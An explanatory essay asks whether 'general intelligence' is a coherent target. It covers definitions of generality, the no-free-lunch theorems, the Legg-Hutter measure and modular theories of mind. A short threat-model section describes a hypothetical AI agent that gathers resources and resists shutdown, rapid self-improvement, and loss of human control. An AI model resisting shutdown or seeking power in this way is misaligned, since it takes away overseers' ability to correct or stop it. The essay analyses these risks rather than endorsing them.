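# Is general intelligence a coherent target, and does it matter for threat models?

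## What "general intelligence" can mean and what a threat model is

General intelligence is the supposed capacity that lets one mind do well at many different tasks, such as cooking, arguing and proving theorems. Psychologists took up the idea in the early twentieth century, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now both name AGI as their goal, and many arguments that AI could be dangerous assume that somebody will build it.

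People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether "general intelligence" names one thing that a system can have more or less of, or a loose bundle of separate skills. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides of the debate that followed largely agreed on what the model did, but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

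Part of the trouble is the word "general". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning alone, and notes that most papers that rely on generality never define it. Better definitions would clear up some of this confusion, but not all of it, because some questions are factual, such as whether one process inside a system produces its many skills.

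### Five senses of "general"

Universality is the most demanding sense: good performance on every computable task. Legg and Marcus Hutter put a formula to it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They picture an agent that exchanges signals with an environment (a game, say, or a maze) and collects rewards from it. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. No computer can calculate K exactly, and the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is not computable either. Universality is therefore an ideal for comparison. Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have publicly disagreed about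 how close humans come to it.

A more modest meaning is breadth, or competent performance across many of the tasks people care about. A domain is a family of related tasks, such as chess, protein design or programming. A specialised system is one that its makers built or trained for a single domain and that has little competence outside it. Any measure of breadth depends on the list of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list from human psychometrics, the science of mental testing. It sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and gives GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also arrive at ten abilities, but they propose a profile that shows, for each ability, the share of a sample of adults that the system outperforms. Other authors disagree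 about how many levels the scale should have. One well-known scheme has only "narrow" and "general", and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside a rival with five levels.

Adaptability is the ability to learn a new task quickly from little experience. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that it should be distinguished from breadth. He argued that developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, given enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may reflect little more than their preparation. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system turns experience into new skill. A recent test in this line, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that count with the human one.

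In the fourth sense, general intelligence is a common mechanism, a single process that produces a system's competence in many domains. Breadth does not prove that a system has one, since a company could put a chess program, a translator and a protein model behind a single menu. The rival view is that a mind is made of modules, each doing one kind of job largely independently of the others. Chollet traces both views through the history of psychology and AI, from John Locke's blank slate to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, and thinks both are probably wrong about humans. People who believe in a common mechanism often compare humans with other apes. Humans build ships and send probes to other planets, and chimpanzees do neither. They argue that evolution cannot have prepared humans for each of these skills separately, so the skills must draw on something shared. The comparison is not evidence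 of whether the skills share one process or several.

The last meaning is the general factor, or g, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across a population of test-takers, human or AI. Researchers look for it when they find a positive manifold, which means that scores on all tests in a set correlate positively with one another. A general factor describes differences within a population, so an individual can have a position on it but not a general factor of their own. Finding a general factor also does not reveal its cause. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the standard objection that a common cause could explain the correlations, but so could many other causal structures. The general factor is the oldest technical meaning of "general intelligence", yet *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that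 AI researchers have largely debated general intelligence without referring to it.

### A chess champion and a chess engine

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match. The five senses of "general intelligence" lead to different judgments of the two players.

| Sense | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | No. Many computable tasks are beyond any human memory or lifespan | No. It earns almost nothing outside chess |
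| Breadth | Yes. Like most adults he reads, argues, cooks and does sums | No. It plays chess |
| Adaptability | Yes. He would still play well if someone changed the rules | No. Engineers would have to rework it |
| Common mechanism | Open. One process or many modules might lie behind his skills | Does not apply. It has one domain, so there is nothing to unify |
| General factor | A set of mental tests would place him relative to other people | No position. It cannot sit the tests |

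The row on adaptability follows an example of Legg and Hutter's, and it shows why playing chess well means different things for a human and for Deep Blue. Humans have to learn chess, so when one plays it well, Chollet argues, we can infer a capacity to learn that would have worked for other skills too, whereas Deep Blue's engineers did most of the learning behind its play.

Kasparov's column also shows how two people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether humans are general. Humans are broad and adaptable but not universal. Even their breadth has limits. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, remarks that few people, if any, are equally good at everything.

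"Human-level" describes how well a system performs, whereas "general" describes how many kinds of task it can handle or learn, so a weak system can be general. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple agent that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward came next. Nine times in ten it repeats whatever has brought the best reward, and otherwise it acts at random. A child could beat it at chess, but it still outranks Deep Blue on their measure because almost every environment has some regularity that it can exploit. The ranking also depends heavily on how the measure weights environments, since those with shorter descriptions count for far more. To use invented numbers, full reward in an environment that needs 20 bits to describe adds about a millionth to an agent's score, while a hundredth of the reward in a 10-bit environment adds ten times as much.

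A strong system can also be narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a rating scheme that treats performance and generality as separate dimensions. It classes AlphaGo, the program that defeated champions at the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and the far more versatile systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI". According to *Unsocial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and denies that matching human intelligence requires general intelligence.

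Human ability is not a fixed standard either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ widely in schooling and in the tools they use, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare a machine with "a human". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) uses chess to argue against overrating human ability. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better.

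### Threat models

A threat model is a chain of premises leading from an AI system's properties to a specified harm. Laying out the premises lets readers check whether each one requires generality, and if so, in which sense. Four threat models recur in the debate.

*Power-seeking by an AI agent.* The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "agent" to mean a system that interacts with the world autonomously, plans ahead and pursues goals. In this threat model, the agent's goals differ from those its developers intended, and it has strategic awareness, meaning that it models the wider world well enough to plan how to gain or keep influence in it. It then gathers resources and resists shutdown because doing so helps it achieve its goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find these same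 means useful.

In *rapid self-improvement*, AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better successors, which do the research even faster. Capabilities then grow faster than people can test or correct the systems.

In *misuse by people*, someone wants to do great harm, for example by releasing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid, but lacks the skill or labour to do it. An AI system supplies what is missing. The system doesn't need goals of its own.

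*Loss of human control through many interacting systems.* Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which respond to one another faster than anyone can follow. People lose the practical ability to control the systems as a whole or stop relying on them, even if no single system seeks power.

### How developers train language models

The systems at the centre of these arguments today are mostly language models, which developers train in two broad stages. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The text includes chemistry,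 court rulings, gossip and computer code, so this one objective trains the model on many domains at once.

Reinforcement learning comes next, usually after some further training on examples of good answers. The model attempts tasks, and a program, a person or another model scores the attempts. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this stage well because a computer can check the answers.

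Knowing how a model is trained is not enough to determine what it learns. Training on programming might make a model better only at programming, or it might also improve the model in other domains, which is called transfer. Much depends on inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its data over others. A network that predicts all kinds of text well could use a common mechanism, many modules, or a mixture of the two.

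### What researchers assume about intelligence

Where the evidence is inconclusive, researchers fall back on prior assumptions. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) places researchers on a spectrum between two positions. Realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that many different processes constitute intelligence, each bound to the setting in which it arose, and that ranking an octopus against a language model is a mistake in principle. Realism combines a claim about a common mechanism with a claim about measurement, and someone could reject both and still grant that GPT-4 had broad abilities.

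Few researchers state their position, so Oldenburg and colleagues infer it from what those researchers do. Realists add up scores across domains and attribute a system's failures to too little scale or data. Pluralists test each domain separately and read the failures as signs of a different kind of cognition. Realists worry most about a superintelligent agent with competence in every domain, while pluralists worry most about separate harms in separate settings, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate positions are common. Their evidence is a reading of selected papers, and their showcase of opposite readings of the same data is weaker than it looks because it pairs the 2023 "sparks" paper with an essay that Melanie Mitchell published in 2021, before GPT-4 existed. They also acknowledge a problem with pluralism, which is that if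 every cognitive strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

When surveyed, researchers agree more about what intelligence is than this suggests. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. About 86% chose generalization as a criterion of intelligence, and 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning, with no significant differences between fields. People who picked generalization also tended to pick adaptability, which puts the common usage closer to Chollet's sense than to a list of skills. Respondents still disagreed about whether the language models of the time, the winter of 2024–25, were intelligent. About 56% of students said they were, while about 77% of senior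 researchers said they were not. Researchers may also agree less about the criteria than these figures suggest, since "reasoning" can mean different things to a linguist and a neuroscientist.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about danger instead, and his 111 respondents fell into two clusters. One sees AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. The other sees it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control unprompted. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. That correlation could mean that the arguments persuade people who read them, or that worried people seek them out. The sample is also small, since only about one in ten of the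 people Field contacted replied. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through a single fellowship programme.

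## The no-free-lunch theorems and whether any learner can be good at everything

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun had said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to humans. He said humans play chess badly, for example, because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory.

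Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Citing the no-free-lunch theorem, he granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he thinks a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that humans had invented the game at all.

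### The case for specialisation

Two months later LeCun made the argument at length in a paper with Goldfeder and two other co-authors. They consider two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that most adults can plan, move about, reason abstractly and recognise what they see. The second is that people can train for almost any occupation, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They find both reasons circular, because the tasks being counted are the ones humans already do. Evolution prepared humans for survival in the physical world, so walking seems easy to us and chess seems hard, while for computers it is the other way round.

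They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they doubt, limits on memory, time and attention confine brains to a tiny fraction of all possible functions. They are right that the fraction is tiny. For example, 40 yes-or-no features distinguish about a trillion possible objects, so an arbitrary rule for sorting those objects into two classes is a list of a trillion answers. Almost none of these rules has a description much shorter than its list, and no human could memorise a list that long.

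Goldfeder and colleagues then say that a definition of AGI must describe something feasible, be consistent, and allow researchers to assess progress towards it. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, since no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They consider the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it refers to a well-educated adult, and they do not regard human abilities as general. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that progress cannot be assessed under this definition because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

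They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system would qualify if it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how fast the system acquires new skills. They leave open which tasks count as useful.

This target is more ambitious than their case for specialisation suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would be general in the sense of being adaptable, and they acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's. It would also be hard to assess, because testers would have to measure how fast it learns on the same endless list of tasks. They mainly dispute whether one system should do all of it. They expect specialised systems to do better, for instance at predicting how proteins fold, and they note that some large models already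 route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

Part of their argument is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each one. This is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, though they present it as another way of putting it. The theorem holds even for learners with unlimited energy and computing power.

### What the theorems state

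David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem about learning in 1996. A year later, he and William Macready published one about search, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates both.

The learning theorem concerns a finite set of inputs, a finite set of labels and an unknown target function f that gives each input its label. A learner receives a training set d, which contains some of the inputs with their labels, and guesses the labels of the rest. Its error Φ is the share of wrong guesses on inputs outside the training set. If all target functions are equally probable, then for every training set d and any two learners A and B

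E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

where E is the expected value. With two possible labels, both sides equal 1/2. A "learner" here is any rule that turns a training set into guesses, including foolish rules such as always guessing 0. Wolpert's full version also allows the labels to be partly random. It does not extend to every way of scoring errors, but it covers the plain count of right and wrong answers.

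In the search theorem, f gives each point a numerical value, and an algorithm looks for a good point by trying one after another, never the same one twice. It may use the values it has found so far to choose the next point. After m trials, Φ scores the algorithm on the values it has found, in whatever way we like. Then for any two algorithms A and B

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

where both sums run over all possible functions f. Suppose we want low values. Over all functions, an algorithm that always moves downhill does no better than one that always moves uphill. Whatever an algorithm gains over its rivals on some functions, it loses on the others.

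### An example with three inputs

Suppose there are three inputs, a, b and c, and two labels, 0 and 1, so there are eight possible target functions. A learner sees the labels of a and b and has to guess the label of c.

| Label of a | Label of b | Label of c | Equal weights | Weights favouring constant functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.400 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
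| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.400 |

Whatever labels the learner sees, exactly two functions fit them, and these two disagree about c, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right for four of the eight functions, or 50%. A learner that sees 0, 0 and guesses 0 again does exactly as well as one that guesses 1.

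The two constant functions could instead have a weight of 0.4 each, with the other six sharing the remaining 0.2 equally. After the learner sees 0, 0, the function must be either the constant 0, with weight 0.4, or the function that gives c the label 1, with weight 0.033. "Same again" is then right with probability 0.4 / 0.433, or about 92%. A learner that guesses "same again" whenever the two labels agree, and anything when they differ, is right about 87% of the time overall. The contrary learner is right about 13% of the time.

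But unequal weights allow learning only if they make the labels the learner has seen informative about those it hasn't. Suppose the two functions in the top rows get 0.4 each instead, and the other six share the rest equally. After the labels 0, 0, the label of c is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true after every other pair of labels.

Learners also have the same distribution of errors across possible histories, not just the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone predicting on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method predicts perfectly in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

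### Whether the world is a uniform draw

Most replies to the theorem reject the equal weights. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet cited the theorem as proof that intelligence is always tied to particular problems, and he used this as one reason to doubt that an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such an AI would probably be catastrophic, pointed out in a reply that year that the theorem averages over worlds with no order in them, while ours is highly regular. A brain that evolved for our ancestors' problems can exploit these regularities in problems that no ancestor ever faced. If this is right, the theorem has no bearing on whether an AI could rapidly improve itself, although Chollet had other reasons for doubt.

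Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, make the same reply mathematically. If every sequence of sky colours is equally probable, a green sky tomorrow is as probable as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They propose giving simpler target functions more weight instead. A function's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces its labels, and each extra bit of length halves the function's weight. They prove that some learner does better than chance under these weights, but call the result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be very small.

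They also prove a stronger result for a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with its training data. Its error is at most about 2K/(nθ), where K is the complexity of the true function in bits, n is the number of inputs and θ is the fraction of inputs in the training set. If a 1,000-bit program can describe the true function, and the training set contains 100,000 of a million inputs, the bound is about 2%. No computer can carry out this method exactly, because no program can find the shortest description in every case.

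The guarantee also requires varied training data. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen strings of four binary digits and label each with its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest hypothesis is that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight. If it sees a random selection of the strings, it will probably find the rule. Preferring simple explanations does not give a learner information about parts of the world from which it has no data.

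Whether real problems are simple in this sense is an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of many tables of data. Fewer than two in a million strings of digits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so labels drawn uniformly at random would almost never compress that much. Most of the real label sets shrank by far more than would be likely by chance.

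They also tested whether a network's inductive bias suits only the domain the network was designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged the columns as if they were pixels, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well to new rows. Language models, including untrained ones, gave higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) adds a check with functions of seven binary inputs. Networks beat chance when the target function was simple, although their average accuracy over all such functions has to be 50%.

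Collections of datasets probably make the world look more orderly than it is, because people compile a dataset when they already suspect that it contains a pattern. This bias matters little for breadth, because people choose the tasks they care about in much the same way.

Wolpert regards the equal weights as a tool for comparing algorithms, and he does not believe that all functions are equally probable either. He objects that Lattimore and Hutter assume weights that make simple functions more probable and then find, unsurprisingly, that some learners do better than others. His example is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing the method that predicts them best. Averaged equally over all target functions, choosing the method that predicts the held-back data worst would work just as well. Scientists would reject that approach, but no one has written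 down the assumption about the world that makes it foolish.

Wolpert also replies to those who say that the true weights are unequal. If we average over all possible sets of weights, he argues, the learners tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond that one can then ask why all sets of weights should count equally. In their view, a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and Wolpert has to justify that assumption. They seem right about the burden of proof, but no one has shown by logic alone that the world favours simple patterns. The evidence that it does is past experience, and as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, using past experience as a guide already assumes some regularity. This problem is no worse for predictions about AI than for other predictions from experience, such as those about bridges.

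### A harder result, without averages

The objection to uniform weights does not apply to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020), because its results use no weights. In the paper, a learner predicts each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before it appears. The learner succeeds if it makes no mistakes after some point.

A learner that always predicts a repeat of the last digit succeeds on every sequence that eventually settles on all 0s or all 1s, while one that always predicts a change succeeds on every sequence that eventually alternates. The two never succeed on the same sequence. Belot calls such learners evil twins, and every learner has an evil twin because reversing all its predictions produces one.

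A third learner can combine the two by starting with "repeat" and switching between "repeat" and "change" after each mistake. It learns everything that either of the others can. But we can defeat it too, by writing down the opposite of its prediction at each step, so that it is wrong every time. If a computer can calculate the learner's predictions, it can also produce this sequence, so the sequence is not random and another learner could predict it perfectly. Belot proves that for every learner there is another that learns everything the first can and more, so no learner is best.

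Failure is also far more common than success. Once a learner has made its last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence it learns is therefore fixed by some finite opening, and all the finite openings, though infinite in number, can be put in a numbered list. The set of all endless sequences is too large for any such list. If we consider only sequences that a program can generate, successes and failures are equally numerous, so Belot uses a finer comparison. He imagines two players who take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many digits as they like. The second player can always ensure that the result is a sequence the learner can't learn. Similar results hold if the learner may keep making mistakes that become ever rarer, or if it gives probabilities instead of definite predictions.

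This qualifies Hassabis's claim that a general system could learn anything computable. A computer with enough memory can run any program, but a learner has to find the right program from the data. No learner whose predictions a computer can calculate will manage this for every computable sequence, however much time, memory and data it has. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff devised a method that learns every computable source of data, and AIXI builds on it. But no program can calculate the method's predictions exactly. A program can only approach them, and it can't calculate how close it has come.

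Even given Belot's results, some learners are more general than others, since the combined learner above covers more than either of its parts. Learning can also succeed when the possibilities are restricted. For example, if we know that the digits come from tosses of one biased coin, estimating the bias is easy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take as input both data and a set of assumptions, which the user can change from one problem to the next. Such a method can be general in the sense that it makes good use of whatever assumptions it receives.

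### Measuring intelligence across all environments

Legg and Hutter accept that a measure of general intelligence has to favour some environments, and they favour simple ones. In *Universal Intelligence*, they informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In one example environment, two coins are tossed and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guessed the number of heads. A good agent notices when the coins are biased and changes its guess. Their measure, Υ, sums the agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, weighting each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

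That length depends on the programming language used, known in the theory as the reference machine. Mazes or coin games, for example, are short to describe in a language that has a built-in command for them.

An example with just these two environments and two agents shows how much this can matter. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the coin game, while Agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. In the maze language, the maze takes 2 bits and the coin game 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. The coin language swaps these lengths and weights.

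| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the coin game | Score with the maze language | Score with the coin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

A is more than twice as intelligent as B by one standard and less than half as intelligent by the other, even though both agents stay the same.

For pure prediction, such effects are limited in the full sum over all environments. A change of language alters every K by at most a fixed amount and adds only a limited number of mistakes to Solomonoff's method. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that nothing similar holds for agents that act. Choosing a different reference machine can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is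 "entirely subjective", even though Hutter himself invented AIXI.

Their proof uses a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a fixed policy, such as always moving left, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that starts from these weights will keep moving left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since an agent's evidence depends on its actions, and this one never tries anything else, it never learns that other moves would not have ended its rewards. A learner that only predicts can correct its errors because it sees the next digit whether its prediction was right or wrong.

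Such machines are contrived, and one could require a natural one instead, but nobody has found an accepted definition of "natural". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. The measure is also not straightforward to turn into a usable test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, because a computer can only approach an agent's score in the limit. The measure does not avoid the problem that Wolpert raised, because choosing a reference machine means choosing which worlds to expect.

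### Which kinds of generality remain possible

These theorems rule out only one of the five senses of general intelligence, universality. Belot's results imply, without any assumption about which tasks are probable, that no system a computer can run will perform well on every computable task. LeCun and his co-authors are right about this, and Hassabis had conceded it for finite systems.

The no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out breadth. Cooking, translation and programming all take place in one world with a good deal of shared structure, so a single learner could have an inductive bias that suits all of them. The theorems do not show that it will, but they also do not show that a specialist must beat it, because they compare performance averaged over all functions, and no one builds a specialist or a generalist to do well on that average. The theorems do limit adaptability. A system can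 learn quickly across many new tasks if those tasks suit its inductive bias, but no system can learn every possible task quickly. A claim that one system is more adaptable than another is therefore incomplete without some description of the tasks.

The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a rule that turns data into guesses. A single process or a hundred modules could carry out the same rule, so the theorems don't bear on whether a learner's abilities share a common mechanism.

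Suppose we tested a population of learners on all eight functions in the example above. Every learner would get the same total, four out of eight. If their scores on single tests still varied, high scores on some tests would have to go with low scores on others. That rules out a positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations between tests from which a general factor is inferred. When psychologists or AI researchers do find a positive manifold, part of the explanation must therefore lie in the choice of tests.

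None of the four threat models requires a system that is good at everything. An agent that seeks power has to predict people, companies and computer networks, all of which show plenty of regularity. Rapid self-improvement requires skill at AI research, and misuse requires skill in a field such as virology. Loss of control through many interacting systems can happen even if each system is quite narrow. LeCun's own reason for not fearing superintelligence is his view that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things. That view doesn't rely on the theorem, and it could be true or false whether or not intelligence is general.

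The theorems guarantee that even a very capable system has blind spots, but they offer little practical help to anyone hoping to use those blind spots to control it. Belot's method for defeating a learner is to work out each of its predictions and then do the opposite, so anyone using this method against a system would have to be able to predict its predictions.

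## Whether minds and neural networks are built from modules

The no-free-lunch theorems leave open whether a learner has a common mechanism or many modules, so researchers have to examine its internal structure to find out. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about the human mind in these terms since 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind*. Machine-learning researchers now ask a similar question about language models.

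### Fodor's modules

Fodor listed nine marks of a module and counted a system as modular if it has most of them to a fair degree. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* (2009, last revised in 2025).

| Mark of a module | Example |
|---|---|
| It deals with one narrow subject | Recognising faces |
| It runs whether we want it to or not | English speakers cannot hear spoken English as mere noise |
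| The rest of the mind has little access to its workings | We know what someone said, but not how we decoded the sounds |
| It is fast | People can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| It cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind | An optical illusion persists after we learn that it is one |
| Its outputs are simple | Vision may deliver "dog" or "chair", but not "proton" |
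| It has its own brain circuitry | One region of the visual cortex seems to handle colour |
| It breaks down in a characteristic way | Brain damage can destroy face recognition and spare other abilities |
| It develops on a schedule | Children say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24 |

Fodor cared most about the fifth mark, which he called informational encapsulation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still look unequal after we measure them, so whatever produces the impression has no access to what we have just learned. Fodor thought this isolation was useful, because an animal that saw what it expected or wanted to see, instead of what was there, would not survive for long.

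Perception may be less isolated than he believed. If a cough covers the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", people hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange. Adults in some hunter-gatherer groups barely experience the Müller-Lyer illusion, which suggests that the environment people grow up in shapes even this part of vision. But neither result shows that a newly acquired belief can change what someone sees.

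Fodor argued that the systems that form beliefs and make decisions are not modular. Anything a person knows might bear on whether they should believe something else, and he thought that a fact about plants could in principle help to settle a question in astronomy. People also prefer beliefs that are simple and that fit the rest of what they believe, and a system can judge the fit only if it can consult those other beliefs, which an encapsulated module cannot do. The argument is persuasive if modules have to be encapsulated, but it shows only that reasoning has wide access to information, not that a single process does the reasoning.

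### The case for massive modularity

Other theorists think reasoning is modular too, a view known as massive modularity. Its best-known advocates are Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology. Steven Pinker brought the view to a wide audience in the 1990s, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers published its fullest defence in 2006.

The main argument for modules starts from the problems our ancestors faced. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, point out that these problems came in a few recurring families, such as finding food, avoiding predators and choosing mates, rather than being a random draw from all possible problems. A method that exploits the regularities of one family can be much faster and more reliable than one that has to work for everything, even if it is useless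 elsewhere. Natural selection would therefore have added one specialised method after another. But this argument, like the no-free-lunch theorems, does not show that each family of problems needs a separate mechanism. The philosopher Richard Samuels has suggested that a few general mechanisms could do as well if they had access to a library of specialised programs.

Carruthers also argued that evolution can improve a complex organism only if its parts can change separately, so a complex mind needs separate parts. Critics reply that many traits change together, and the sizes of different brain areas seem to do so. Another of his arguments was that a mental process has to finish in a reasonable time, so it cannot have access to everything a person knows. But a process can have access to all of that knowledge without searching all of it, just as a reader can use a library without reading every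 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that compelling general arguments for massive modularity are hard to find.

Carruthers could argue that the mind is massively modular only by relaxing Fodor's definition of a module. His modules may draw on some, but not all, outside information, and they may share parts. Even with this looser definition, he did not always claim that the whole mind is modular, and *Moderately Massive Modularity* describes it as massively but not wholly so.

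### Cheats and the Wason selection task

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* recounts that only five of the first 128 students got this right. Another 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

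Cosmides found that people do much better when the rule describes an exchange and breaking it means cheating. She and her colleagues report that 5–30% of people solve versions with a purely descriptive rule, while 65–80% solve versions about exchanges, even strange ones involving tattoos and cassava root. They infer that humans have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheaters.

Better logic cannot explain the improvement, because in some versions looking for cheats leads people to the logically wrong cards. For the rule "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root", the logically correct cards are those for people with a tattoo and people without cassava. With rules of this form, people instead chose the cards that would expose cheats, which in this example are those for people who received cassava and people without a tattoo.

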